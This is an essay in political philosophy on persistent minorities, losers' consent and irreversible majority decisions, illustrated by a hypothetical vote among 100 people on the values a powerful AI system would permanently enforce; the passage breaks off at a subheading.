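# Persistent minorities and irreversible decisions about AI under majority rule

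## What is a persistent minority, and why do decisions about AI raise the question?

Majority rule is a way for a group to choose between two options. Every vote counts the same, and the option with more than half the votes wins. A persistent minority is a group that votes together and loses all, or nearly all, of the votes that matter to it. This makes it false to tell its members that they can win next time, which is what people who lose under majority rule usually hear.

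Suppose 100 voters decide ten issues by majority, and on every issue a bloc of 60 votes together against a bloc of 40. The 40 lose all ten times, even though nobody cheated and everyone had an equal vote on each issue.

Without blocs, the voters could still split 60 to 40 on every issue, with chance deciding each time who is on which side. A voter would then win six votes in ten on average, and the chance of losing all ten would be 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in 9,500. The ten tallies are the same with or without blocs, so an observer who saw only the tallies could not tell whether the group had a persistent minority.

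The example changes if the tenth decision is permanent. The first nine issues are ordinary matters, such as a tax rate or the route of a road, that a later vote can change. The tenth is the choice of values that a very powerful AI system will enforce, which no later vote can change once the system is running. Such a system might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a capable human, or superintelligence, which far outperforms the best humans at nearly all such tasks. Developers already train AI systems to follow chosen values or principles, which together make up a system's alignment target. If a system were powerful enough, and nobody could retrain or replace it, a vote on its alignment target would settle a great deal about how all 100 people live from then on. This would be a lock-in, a state in which some values, institution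 or distribution of power is very likely to last for an extremely long time. People disagree about whether such a lock-in could happen, but the example assumes it does.

### The case for the 60

The 60 have a serious argument for majority rule. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when a group chooses between two options, only majority rule meets four conditions at once. It gives a result for any set of votes, counting a tie as a result. It treats all voters alike, so nothing changes if two people trade ballots. It treats both options alike, so if everybody switches sides, the result switches too. Finally, when one voter shifts toward an option, the shift breaks a tie in that option's favor and never makes it lose.

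The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry defines majority rule as a sum. A vote for the first option counts as 1, a vote for the second counts as −1, and the sign of the total decides the winner. In the example, the total is 60 − 40 = 20, so the first option wins.

The proof is short and can be shown with the 100 voters. Since the rule treats all voters alike, only the count matters. Suppose the count is 50 to 50. If everyone switches sides, the count is still 50 to 50, so the result must stay the same. But the rule also treats both options alike, so the result must flip. Only a tie meets both requirements. If one voter then switches, making the count 51 to 49, the tie must break toward the larger side. More voters switching the same way cannot undo that, so the larger side also wins at 60 to 40.

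Any other rule breaks at least one of the four conditions. Hansen's lecture slides, *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (2009), which share their title with May's paper, give for each condition a rule that breaks only that one. Two of these rules would help the 40. If a proposal needs a two-thirds majority, the 60 cannot pass it alone, so the 40 get their way whenever they are defending the default, but the rule then favours the default over the alternative. If an option can win only by a unanimous vote, 60 to 40 is a deadlock, but it remains one even if a voter changes sides and makes it 61 to 39.

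So anyone who wants to help the 40 by changing how a single two-way vote works has to give up something that sounds fair. That is a real loss, though the theorem does not measure its size. The Stanford entry gives an example where people accept this loss willingly. A jury starts from a presumption of innocence, so it does not treat "guilty" and "not guilty" alike.

### What the theorem leaves out

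May's conditions apply to one set of ballots at a time, and those ballots leave out much of what matters to the 40.

A ballot records only which option a voter prefers, or that the voter is indifferent, so majority rule ignores how strongly people care. If the 60 lean slightly toward one side of issue three and the 40 would give up almost anything to get the other, the 60 still win by 20 votes.

Majority rule also ignores earlier votes. The tenth vote is decided by its own ballots alone, whether the 40 have won five of the previous nine votes or none. Computer scientists study this problem under the name "perpetual voting". *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) opens with a small-scale version of the 60 and the 40. Eight friends go out to dinner every weekend, five always want pizza and three always want curry, and a majority vote sends them to the pizza place every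 time. The paper contrasts this with a standard from Martin Lackner, who introduced the field in 2020. He proposed that where preferences never change and everyone approves of just one option, each option should win in proportion to its supporters. Over eight weekends, that means five pizza dinners and three curry dinners. To meet this standard, a rule must let three people outvote five on some evenings. This breaks May's equal treatment of voters on those evenings, even if the rule applies the same formula to everyone over the whole run. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) tested a range of such rules and found that few of them behave proportionally even in this very simple setting.

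The theorem also doesn't consider whether voters can undo the result. The economists Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, call the standard argument for majority rule, May's included, a static one. They compare it with votes that a simple majority could decide, such as the British referendum of 2016 on leaving the European Union and the independence referendums in Quebec in 1995 and Scotland in 2014. In these votes, a win for leaving was final, at least for a generation or so, while a win for staying only postponed the question. Before the British vote, Nigel Farage, a leading campaigner for leaving, warned that a narrow win for staying would be "unfinished business". May's requirement that a rule treat both options alike is much less obviously right when a later vote can correct only one of the two results than when it can correct either.

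Counting wins over time does not solve this problem. Under Lackner's standard, the 40 would win four of the ten issues. The 60 could meet that standard exactly by conceding four ordinary issues and keeping the tenth, the permanent decision, because a count of wins gives that decision the same weight as the route of the road.

May's theorem also applies only to votes between two options. With three, majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of the voters rank the options x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the rest z, x, y, then two-thirds prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x. An AI system might enforce any one of many sets of values, so before the 100 voters can vote between two, somebody has to choose which two are on the ballot. A majority vote between those two does not check that choice.

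### Losing once, always losing, and losing a right

The 40 might complain that they lost a vote, that they lose every vote, or that the majority violated their rights. These are different complaints, but writers on the subject often treat them as one.

Losing a vote is not much of a complaint by itself, according to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who opposes letting courts strike down legislation. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) separates the decisional minority, the people who voted on the losing side, from the topical minority, the people whose rights or interests the decision is about. The two groups can be quite different, since many men vote for abortion rights and many women vote against them. For Waldron, a voter who loses has suffered tyranny only if the decision was wrong about somebody's rights and the voter is one of the people it wronged.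 Having one's opinion passed over is not tyranny if the majority took one's interests properly into account.

Majority tyranny is a majority violating the rights of a minority, and it can happen without a persistent minority. In the example of 100 voters without blocs, 60 might vote on issue four to close the only place of worship that ten of the others use. Those ten would lose a right even if they had won most of their other votes that year.

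A majority can also sincerely try to treat a minority well, but by a standard the minority never shares, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry describes. The entry mentions indigenous peoples within developed societies as groups that have faced the problem of always losing. It argues that a persistent minority's position can be highly oppressive even when nobody intends it to be, because people have an interest in correcting for the biases of others and in living in a world that makes sense to them, and a group that never gets its way can do neither. In the example, the 60 might fund the schools of the 40 generously and still decide, each time, what the children learn.

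Waldron would not accept that every group that keeps losing votes has a special claim. Bolsheviks in the United States lose constantly, but he thinks they do not need special protection from courts for that reason. He worries about groups that are cut off from everyone else and share too few interests with others to build coalitions, so that the people who lose the votes are also the people whose rights the votes concern. He and the Stanford entry need not disagree about a single lost vote. The difficulty is his proviso that the majority take the losers' interests "properly into account", because when the blocs are fixed, it is always the 60, and not the 40, who judge what is proper. Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, goes further and argues that a persistent minority lacks the public equality that gives democratic decisions their authority.

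The term "tyranny of the majority" can blur the difference between persistently losing votes and having one's rights violated. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) uses it for a situation in which the majority's preferences consistently outweigh those of minority groups, which need not violate anyone's rights. The difference matters in practice because an institution that addresses one problem may not address the other. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, distinguishes devices that protect individual rights, such as the US Bill of Rights, from devices such as the Senate filibuster, which protect the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights. If none of the ten issues involved a right, the 40 would still lose on all ten under a perfectly enforced bill of rights.

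### Persistence and irreversibility

An irreversible decision is one whose effects later voters cannot undo, or can undo only at a prohibitive cost. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way. If the 100 voters pick a bad tax rate and correct it two years later, nobody gets the two years back, but the decision still counts as reversible here because the rate can be changed. The definition mentions cost because many effects can be undone in theory but not in practice. Sunstein's main case is climate change, which threatens to be irreversible "for all practical purposes" because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

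Persistence and irreversibility both keep losers from winning next time, but in different ways, and either can occur without the other. The first nine votes of the two blocs show persistence alone. Each of those decisions can be repealed, but the 40 will lose any repeal vote because the same 60 people will vote the same way.

To see the effect of irreversibility alone, suppose the voters without blocs reach the tenth issue, where the decision is permanent, and 40 of them lose. On average, those 40 have won five or six of the previous nine votes, so they have no grounds to say that the system shuts them out. But they can't reopen this decision, and neither can the winners. If eleven of the 60 winners come to regret their choice, the decision stands even though a majority of 51 to 49 now opposes it. It also binds everyone who joins the group later and had no vote.

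If the blocs are fixed and the tenth decision is permanent, the 40 face both at once. An irreversible decision can also produce a persistent minority where none existed. If the AI system enforces its values across many areas of life, the people who lost the tenth vote will lose again on every later issue that those values settle, even if the blocs have broken up.

Voters in the Quebec and Scottish referendums could put off an irreversible choice by voting for the status quo. With AI, the status quo may itself be rapid change, as companies and governments go on building more powerful systems while the 100 voters wait to decide. If one of those systems ends up enforcing values that nobody voted on, both the 40 and the 60 will have lost permanently.

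## Does a group that always loses have an equal say?

The 40 voters in the losing bloc each have one vote on every issue, just like the 60 in the majority. If an equal say is just an equal vote, the 40 have an equal say. Some philosophers reply that a vote has less power when the voter belongs to the smaller bloc. Others accept that the votes have the same power but argue that equality requires something more.

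### How much power does each voter have?

One way to measure a voter's power is by the probability that their vote is decisive, meaning that the result would have been different had they chosen the other option. The best-known measure of this kind assumes that everyone else votes independently and is equally likely to choose either option. *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny, 2023) attributes it to Lionel Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965. Theorists call it an a priori measure because it depends only on the voting rule, not on what the voters actually want.

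Suppose a proposal needs 51 of the 100 votes to pass. A voter decides the result only if exactly 50 of the other 99 are in favor. If those 99 people each vote by tossing a fair coin, the probability of this is the number of ways to choose 50 people out of 99, divided by 2 to the 99th power, which is about 0.08. The calculation doesn't depend on which bloc the voter belongs to, so the probability is the same for all 100 voters.

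If every voter tossed a coin, they would all have equal success as well as equal power. Each would get their way about 54 percent of the time, slightly more than half because their own vote occasionally decides the result. But the voters are in fixed blocs, and the 40 never get their way. If the calculation uses the blocs' actual votes, power is still equal, but only because everyone has zero power. No single voter can change the result, since a proposal backed by the 60 would still pass with 59 votes if one of them defected, or with 61 if one of the 40 joined them.

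| | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on each issue | 1 | 1 |
| A priori voting power | about 8% | about 8% |
| Chance of a decisive vote, given the blocs | 0 | 0 |
| Issues won out of ten | 10 | 0 |

Some political theorists, including Brian Barry and Keith Dowding, distinguish having power from being likely to get what one wants. On their view, members of a persistent minority may be unlucky, but they are no less powerful than anyone else.

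### The power of numbers

Arash Abizadeh, a political philosopher, thinks this diagnosis leaves out a real kind of power. On issue after issue, a member of the 60 can count on a majority to favor the same proposals, without commanding or persuading anyone. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), he calls this the power of numbers and argues that it can make majority rule violate political equality. If the 40 have less power despite their equal votes, formally unequal procedures may sometimes be necessary to make people equal. His example is federalism, which can let a group that is small nationally decide some matters in a region where it is large.

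Abizadeh limits this to minorities whose members vote alike because they share a position in some other social structure, such as language, ethnicity, race, class or geography. Libertarians and Bolsheviks do not qualify. The 40 would therefore have a claim if they spoke a minority language, but not if they shared only an unpopular view about which values an AI system should enforce.

Ingham and Kolodny test the idea on an extreme case. A country with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters holds a regular referendum on whether to have white supremacy. All the white voters always vote for it, and all the black voters always vote against it. Ingham and Kolodny take it as given that each black voter has an objection, but they conclude that the objection probably cannot be that each black voter has less voting power than each white voter.

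Their reasoning also applies to the 60 and the 40. Abizadeh gives partial credit to votes that help an option win without being decisive, and more credit when the winning side is smaller. A member of the 60 who votes with her bloc gets credit for one of 60 winning votes. A member of the 40 who crossed over would get almost the same credit, for one of 61. Either would get none for voting with the losing side. Their power is therefore almost equal, unless a change in one person's vote would also change other people's votes.

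Abizadeh's thesis depends on what philosophers call a backtracking counterfactual, which reasons from a changed choice back to a changed past. The 60 vote alike because of something in their circumstances. One might reason that if any one of them had wanted the opposite, those circumstances would have been different, and so the other 59 would have wanted the opposite too.

Ingham and Kolodny object that nobody should assess power like this. Suppose a boss threatens to fire any worker who votes for a union, and everyone votes against it. If one worker had voted in favor, it might have been because the boss had never made the threat, in which case the others would also have voted in favor and the union would have won. It would be a cruel joke to tell that worker that she therefore had the power, with the others, to bring in the union. Assessing her power on voting day requires holding the past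 fixed, including the threat, and changing only her vote.

Assessed like this, a member of a minority can even come out ahead. Ingham and Kolodny imagine five voters, of whom the first usually stands alone against the other four. Sometimes, with a probability below one half, voters 2 and 3 take her side and she wins three to two. On Abizadeh's scoring, a winning vote scores 1 if it is one of three, 3/4 if it is one of four and 3/5 if it is one of five, and a losing vote scores nothing. Let the probability that voters 2 and 3 join her be 0.2. The comparison is with voter 5, who always opposes her:

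- **Voting for the option that voter 1 prefers.** Voter 1 expects a score of 0.2, because she wins only when voters 2 and 3 join her. Voter 5 would expect 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.15.
- **Voting for the option that voter 5 prefers.** Voter 1 would be decisive with probability 0.2 and would make the vote unanimous with probability 0.8, so she would expect 0.2 + 0.8 × 3/5 = 0.68. Voter 5 expects 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6.

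Voter 1 scores higher on both options, even though she loses four votes in five. The same holds whenever the probability is above 3/23 (about 0.13) and below one half.

This is a problem for Abizadeh's thesis, but it is also a reason to doubt the scoring. Voter 1 gets her best score by voting for something she opposes, which is no comfort to someone who keeps losing. Ingham and Kolodny themselves doubt that democracy requires equal power in a sense that depends on how people are likely to vote. Swing voters have more of this kind of power than loyal partisans, and few people would call that undemocratic.

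They also doubt that Abizadeh can avoid granting compensation to the Bolsheviks. Suppose a million people always vote as the Bolshevik party leaders advise and two million always vote the opposite way. One could say that if a Bolshevik had voted differently, it would have been on the leaders' advice, so the two million would have switched too and beaten her again. If this backtracking shows that an ethnic minority lacks power, it shows the same about the Bolsheviks, and both groups would be due compensation.

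Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, continues to defend the broader idea that people can have power over outcomes they do not cause. For example, a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his every wish is powerful even if he does nothing. That seems right, but his henchmen would act differently if he wanted something else. The other 59 members of a voting bloc would not change their votes because one member had changed her mind. So the example does not support the claim that each member of the 60 has more power than each member of the 40.

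The critics have the better argument about individual voting power. They accept that a persistent minority can still have other complaints. The black voters in their example could object that they never get what they want, or that white supremacy oppresses them. They could also object to the power of the white voters as a group, since the result would have flipped if all the white voters had voted the other way. Ingham and Kolodny suggest that unequal power between groups may matter in its own right in societies with a history of injustice between groups, but they do not develop the idea.

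### Public equality

Thomas Christiano defends democracy with an argument that does not depend on measuring voting power. He starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and tend to be biased toward their own interests. Christiano (2011) argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that, in these conditions, a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see, which he calls public equality. Democracy achieves this by giving everyone an equal say in common affairs, so people who lose a vote normally have a duty to obey the result. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, in its *Democracy* entry, people who ignore a democratic law because they think it unjust are claiming a greater right than their fellow citizens to decide how everyone should live.

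For Christiano, people have a claim to a say because of certain interests, including an interest in having others affirm them as equals. Always losing sets back these interests. A majority that can always win without compromise does not have to listen to the minority, which effectively has no way to influence law and policy. Since everybody can see this, the society is publicly treating the minority as inferior.

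Christiano therefore holds that a persistent minority undercuts the authority of the majority's decisions, which is a stronger claim than that the minority's grievances outweigh its duty to obey. He gives the example of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If democratic decisions always had some moral weight, that weight might be enough to justify this small wrong to one person. Christiano finds this plainly unacceptable, and he concludes that a decision that clearly violates public equality has no authority to weigh against the wrong it does. If he is right about persistent minorities too, the 40 lack the usual reason to obey the 60.

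Christiano would still limit democracy by undemocratic means only if there were good evidence that the alternative would violate public equality much less, and he doubts that giving power to an even smaller minority would reliably protect people. For persistent minorities, he recommends partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation, with indigenous peoples as the main case. Neither remedy easily fits the tenth issue in the example. A single AI system that enforces one set of values on all 100 people leaves little room for autonomy, and the 60 can consult the 40 at length and still outvote them.

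Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, objects that Christiano shifts from judging the procedure to judging its results. Christiano normally holds that a fair vote binds people even when it produces an unjust law. For persistent minorities, however, he adds a minimum outcome standard, under which a society treats a group unjustly if it leaves the group's interests below some threshold. Ten asks why this standard should help only persistent minorities. A democratic majority might treat desperate migrants very unjustly, or impose excessive prison sentences because it believes popular myths about crime, and the migrants and prisoners could suffer more than a group that always loses votes.

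Ten also doubts that a persistent minority suffers from public inequality at all. The minority may keep losing because of how people's interests happen to cluster, not because of any policy. Its members still vote and exercise their rights on the same terms as everyone else.

Christiano replies that a persistent minority lacks the means of influencing common decisions that democracy exists to provide. In his view, other injustices, even major ones, do not undermine democracy's authority unless they amount to public inequality. He wants every significant group to have some minimum of input, which he thinks still allows a wide variety of results.

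The reply explains why always losing is more like being denied the vote than like living under a harsh law. It does not fully answer Ten, because a minimum of input is different from a minimum of satisfied interests. If the 60 fund the 40's schools and hospitals generously, the 40's interests might be satisfied well above any reasonable minimum without the 40 deciding anything. If the 60 consult the 40 carefully before every vote, the 40 have some input but may still lose everything they care about. Christiano needs to say which of these two minorities has a claim against the majority.

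### The defense of equal votes

Niko Kolodny's account of democracy, which concerns how people stand toward one another, explains why equal votes might be enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, political decisions involve force, and people with more power over the use of force have a higher social status, so political power must be equal. Equal votes seem to meet this requirement, since no member of the 60 has more control over a decision than any member of the 40. They give each person an equal opportunity to influence the result, but not a right to have others agree.

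Jeremy Waldron offers another defense. He distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote is about. A wrong decision about rights may be tyrannical whoever makes it, but Waldron thinks it is somewhat less tyrannical when it is made by majority vote, because everyone could at least take part as an equal. The Bolsheviks of the previous section have had that chance to take part and convinced no one.

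Waldron makes this argument for societies in which most people care about everyone's rights and do not simply vote for their own interests. He accepts that it can fail elsewhere, for example where white legislators vote for white privilege and black legislators lose. Ingham and Kolodny's referendum is such a case.

The permanent decision about AI makes it harder to separate the voters who lose from the people affected. On abortion or affirmative action, many voters are deciding mostly about other people's lives. But an AI system that enforced its values on all 100 people would affect everyone, including the 40 who voted against those values. This alone does not make the decision tyrannical by Waldron's test.

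One can also defend majority rule by denying that it has to produce persistent minorities. In *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, a conference paper written against Abizadeh's article, Stojanović (2026) argues that frequent referendums can, under certain conditions, solve the problem for good. People have many identities at once, so members of an ethnic or religious minority will sometimes be on the winning side when they vote on one issue at a time. He thinks the problem is worst in purely representative systems, where people can only elect representatives every few years.

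Suppose 25 of the 60 agree with 30 of the 40 about the route of the road. In a referendum they win, 55 to 45. If voters could only elect a government and voted by bloc, the government of the 60 might well choose the other route. Separate votes help here because opinions about roads cut across the blocs, but they don't help the 40 in the original example, who already vote on each issue separately and lose all ten votes. Religious, ethnic and economic interests sometimes combine to leave groups with little or nothing in common, as Ten points out, and referendums would not change that. Frequent votes also don't give the losing side a second chance when a decision can be made only once.

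### The vote, the chance of winning, or the record

The disagreement is about what should be equal. If it is the vote, the 40 had an equal say on all ten issues, including the permanent one, and having their fundamental values at stake would not entitle them to a different procedure. They could still argue that the decision violates their rights, but they would have to persuade people of that, and 60 of the 100 have voted against them. The advantage of this view is that nobody has to judge whose values are fundamental or how much each person stands to lose. Some philosophers think that people with more at stake should have more influence, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, question whether equal power is the right ideal for democracy.

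If equality concerns the chance of winning, it matters that the 40 can predict that they will lose. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, argues that majority rule may be undemocratic as well as unjust when it permanently excludes a minority, because its members effectively have no influence. Unlike Abizadeh, he includes groups that share only their political preferences. He would still not let the Ku Klux Klan get its way, but because its policies are unjust, not because it is a minority.

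Peter Jones's essay *Political Equality and Majority Rule* (1983) describes a group that the majority predictably outvotes. One of the best-known arguments for majority rule gives such a group no reason to accept it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douglas Rae argued in 1969 that majority rule gives people the best chance of getting what they want in the long run, assuming they do not know how often they will be in the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 voters always outvote the other 40. Someone equally likely to be any of the 100 has a 60 percent chance of winning each vote, but once she learns that she is one of the 40, her chance is zero.

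On this view, the 60 owe the 40 a procedure that gives them some chance of winning, such as drawing one ballot at random and letting it decide. Over many ordinary issues, the 40 would win about four times in ten. A chance is worth much less in a single permanent decision about fundamental values, because the losing bloc would be left with only the knowledge that it could have won. The 40 would also have a 40 percent chance of imposing their values on the 60 for good.

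If equality concerns the record of outcomes, the nine earlier defeats strengthen the claim of the 40 on the tenth issue. As with Lackner's standard, though, counting wins is too crude. Decisions that affect people's fundamental values must count for more, much as Christiano's threshold is based on how well a group's interests are doing. By that standard, the 60 should not settle the AI system's values alone if the result would leave the 40 below the threshold, even if the 40 had won most of the earlier votes. The same reasoning would cover people who belong to no bloc and lose something fundamental only once, a conclusion Ten's objection also leads to. The standard also requires someone to judge how much each group has lost, and if the majority judges, the 40 will again depend on the 60.

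## Why should losers accept a vote that cannot be reversed?

Losers' consent is the willingness of people who lost a vote to accept the result and keep following the system's rules. Winners have no reason to object to a result, so a vote settles a dispute only if the losers accept it. In the example of the 100 voters, the 60 need the 40 to pay the tax they voted against and come back for the next vote, instead of refusing to pay or breaking away.

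The best-known explanation, from Adam Przeworski's *Democracy and the Market* (1991), is that parties accept defeat because they expect to have a chance to win later under the same institutions. The essential feature of democracy, he wrote, is that "nothing is decided definitively". In *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (2017), Andrae points out that this line means little unless people can both repeal a decision and undo its consequences.

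### What a future chance is worth

Suppose a win is worth 1 to a voter in each period and a loss is worth 0, and she wins each vote with probability q. She discounts the future, so a benefit one period later is worth only a fraction d of the same benefit now. If she loses today, the next vote is worth dq to her, the one after that d²q, and so on, which adds up to dq/(1 − d).

With d = 0.9 and q = 0.5, this comes to 0.45/0.1 = 4.5, so if she accepts today's loss, future votes are worth four and a half wins to her. A member of a persistent minority has q = 0, so future votes are worth nothing to her, however patient she is. A decision that settles everything for good also reduces this value to 0, whatever q was before, because there are no later votes to win.

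| With d = 0.9 | Value after winning | Value after losing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes, even chances | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| One vote that settles everything, even chances | 10 | 0 |
| Repeated votes, persistent minority | (never wins) | 0 |

The winner of an ordinary vote gets 1 now and expects 4.5 from later periods. The winner of the permanent vote gets 1 now and in every later period, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Winning is therefore worth 1 more than losing in the ordinary vote and 10 more in the permanent one. Before the vote, though, someone with even chances of winning values both arrangements at 5. She might reasonably agree to a permanent vote in advance, then lose it and have nothing further to gain from keeping her word.

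Whether a loser accepts defeat also depends on what she could get by resisting. Suppose the losers could overthrow the system with a probability of 0.2, would lose 1 by trying, and would get their way in every period if they succeeded. Resistance would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. That is less than the 4.5 that a loser with even chances in future votes expects from accepting the result, so she would accept it, but more than the 0 that a persistent minority expects, so its members would fight. If the probability of success were only 0.05, resistance would be worth −0.5, and even the persistent minority would give in.

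Giving in for that reason is hardly consent. Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, uses the sociologist Georg Simmel's distinction between a minority that yields because resistance would be useless and one that recognizes the vote as a decision of a whole to which it belongs. In Vobruba's view, only a minority that could leave seriously tests this recognition. If an AI system enforced the result of the tenth vote everywhere, the 40 could neither resist nor leave, and their obedience would not show whether they accepted the result.

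Most permanent decisions leave much of what a voter cares about open to later votes. Let k be the share of her concerns that a decision settles for good. If she loses, her remaining prospect is (1 − k) × 4.5. For someone who lives far from a planned nuclear power plant, k might be 0.02, which leaves 4.41. For a farmer next door, it might be 0.8, which leaves 0.9. If voters chose values that an AI system then enforced in most areas of life, k could be close to 1 for everyone on the losing side.

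Merely expecting such a decision can weaken losers' consent. If people think there is a 50% chance in each period that votes will stop mattering, d falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the prospect falls from 4.5 to about 0.4. They then have less reason to accept an ordinary defeat now, even if the lock-in never comes.

### Majorities that shift

The arithmetic takes q as given. In *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), Nicholas Miller explained why q might be well above zero for almost everyone. In a pluralist society, people divide along different lines on different issues, so opponents on one issue are allies on another. This pattern makes majority preferences more likely to form cycles, in which any option that wins can lose to some other option. Miller thought this instability, which voting theorists had mostly seen as a defect, helps to keep the political system stable, because losers can always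 hope to split the winning coalition and so have a reason to keep taking part.

In the cycle described earlier, three groups of voters rank the options x, y and z differently. If x is in force, the two-thirds who prefer z to x can replace it with z. A different two-thirds can then replace z with y, and another can replace y with x. Each group gets its first choice some of the time. If the choice is made permanent while x is in force, two-thirds of the voters will still prefer z but will no longer be able to replace x.

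Miller's reason for accepting defeat fails when voting blocs are fixed, even if every law can be repealed. Vobruba addresses both fixed blocs and irreversibility, hypothesizing that minorities are more likely to accept defeat if their interests resemble the majority's in content and strength, if they expect that the decision can be reversed, and if the disagreement does not follow territorial lines. For Vobruba, reversibility matters because it gives the minority a later chance to become the majority.

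### How losers actually react

Surveys consistently find that losers support the political system less than winners do. *Losers' Consent*, a 2005 book by Christopher Anderson and four co-authors, uses the European Values Study of 1999–2000 to compare 18 old democracies with 15 post-Communist countries. According to a summary by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, losers were less supportive on every dimension, including belief in the core principles of democracy, and losing had a stronger negative effect in the newer democracies.

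That difference fits Przeworski's account. Losers in an old democracy have often seen governments change hands, whereas many people in the post-Communist countries had known only about ten years of competitive elections. But the two groups of countries also differed in wealth and in many other ways, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations.

Electoral rules seem to matter too. Farrer and Zingher (2018) report that Anderson and his co-authors found more losers' consent in Western European countries with proportional electoral systems. Losing an election is less bad where a party with 40 percent of the votes gets about 40 percent of the seats and may join a coalition, so the finding may have little to do with losers' chances of winning later.

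Part of the gap also comes from the winners. The Loop's *Losing the vote, losing the faith* reports that after the British general elections of 2015 and 2019, polarized losers became substantially less satisfied with democracy and polarized winners became more satisfied. The effects were much stronger in 2019.

The evidence on people who lose repeatedly is less clear. *Satisfaction with Democracy and the Winner/Loser Debate* covers 31 countries and considers voters' past wins and losses as well as their ideological distance from the government. Past results made only a marginal difference to satisfaction, and ideological distance also mattered. A voter whose party never governs may not mind much if the government does roughly what she wants. Loveless (2020) urges researchers to take "serial losing" more seriously. But supporters of a party that has lost several elections are only roughly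 comparable to the 40, who lose on every issue and have no prospect of winning.

Referendums come closer to the tenth vote, since they settle one question directly. *How turnout majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result* (Arnesen, 2019) summarizes an experiment that Arnesen and three colleagues ran in Norway. They varied the turnout, majority size and outcome of a referendum on European Union membership, and asked people whether the government should follow the result. The share who said yes ranged from about a quarter to virtually everyone, depending on the combination.

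People on the losing side were much less likely to say yes, whatever the turnout and majority. They also needed a larger majority than the winners did before they would treat the result as a mandate. Arnesen concludes that it will be difficult, if not impossible, to get people to agree on what a fair democratic procedure is. That may be too pessimistic, because people can agree on a rule before they know the result. But the finding does show that a rule that looked fair before the vote may not look fair to the people who lose.

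In later experiments with 17,956 respondents in six European countries, Arnesen also found that it takes more to make people accept an unwanted change than an unwanted status quo (*The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule*). Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) again found an effect of this status quo bias across seven countries, along with a worry that the apparent majority might be false (*Beyond the Ballot*).

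People who wanted change and lost can often ask for another vote, so concern about future chances could explain the bias, but so could a preference for the familiar. The experiments varied the turnout, the margin and the outcome, but not whether a later vote could reverse the decision, so their results fit either explanation. Survey answers about an imagined referendum are also weak evidence of what people would do after losing a real, irreversible one.

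### The West German debate

In the early 1980s, large protest movements in West Germany opposed nuclear power and the stationing of new American medium-range missiles. Parliament approved the missiles on 22 November 1983. Four days later, Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe published an essay on the limits of majority rule in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, a supplement to the weekly *Das Parlament*.

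John Locke argued that a majority may bind everyone only because everyone first agreed to form one political body. A majority's right to rule is therefore something like a license, which depends on a sense of belonging together that the majority did not create but can destroy. Majority decisions are also open to revision, which matters because it preserves disagreement instead of extinguishing it. For about a century, economic growth made losing easier to accept, because most conflicts were about shares of a rising income and governments could usually offer the losers something.

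They thought nuclear power and missiles were different because both threatened what a minority regarded as normal life. They cited the people around Wyhl, the site of a planned nuclear power plant, who feared that their farming region on the upper Rhine would become an industrial one for their children and grandchildren. The missiles, they said, would cut the warning time before a nuclear attack from about fifteen minutes to six. They argued that even a one-in-ten-million chance of losing a region changes something if the state knowingly accepts it, because people can no longer take for granted that they will always be able to live there.

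Guggenberger and Offe concluded that nobody may "change the world" with 51 percent of the votes, and that people do not accept being outvoted on existential questions. They argued that what the losers have at stake must never outweigh the civil peace that majority rule secures, and that a majority endangers this peace when it irreversibly damages the core of a minority's normal life. They did not want to abolish majority rule, and they blamed its decline on the politicians who overstretched it. In a 1984 essay, reviewed by Chaloupek (2004) in *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, Offe proposed supplementing it with measures such as federal procedures, decentralization and more proportional representation.

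Guggenberger and Offe predict that minorities will not obey, and they also claim that the majority has no moral right to demand obedience. The prediction could be true without the moral claim, since a group does not gain rights just by being ready to fight. Because Guggenberger and Offe tie the limit to what a minority believes is at stake, any group that feels threatened enough could invoke it. In the example, the 60 might feel as strongly about the AI system's values as the 40 do.

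#### Who decides instead?

The legal scholar Reinhold Zippelius (1987) answered them four years later in the same publication. He argued that if a binding procedure is meant to keep the peace, people need it most for existential questions, because they are unlikely to start a civil war over minor ones. He then asked who should decide if the majority may not. The alternative is to let a minority or an individual decide because they claim better insight than everyone else, but others can make the same claim for opposite views. Such a dispute ends in a war of faith or in the rule of whichever faith wins.

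The danger of rule by a minority is real. In *Democratic majority principle in trouble?* (2020), Bangert recalls that the philosopher Hans Jonas considered whether a benevolent tyrant might have to suspend democratic institutions to avert an environmental catastrophe. Bangert rejects such central rule but still looks for a way to judge when an occasional suspension of majority rule is justified. Guggenberger and Offe could reply that they wanted negotiation, not minority rule. But if negotiations fail, someone still has to decide what to do.

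#### Not deciding can be irreversible too

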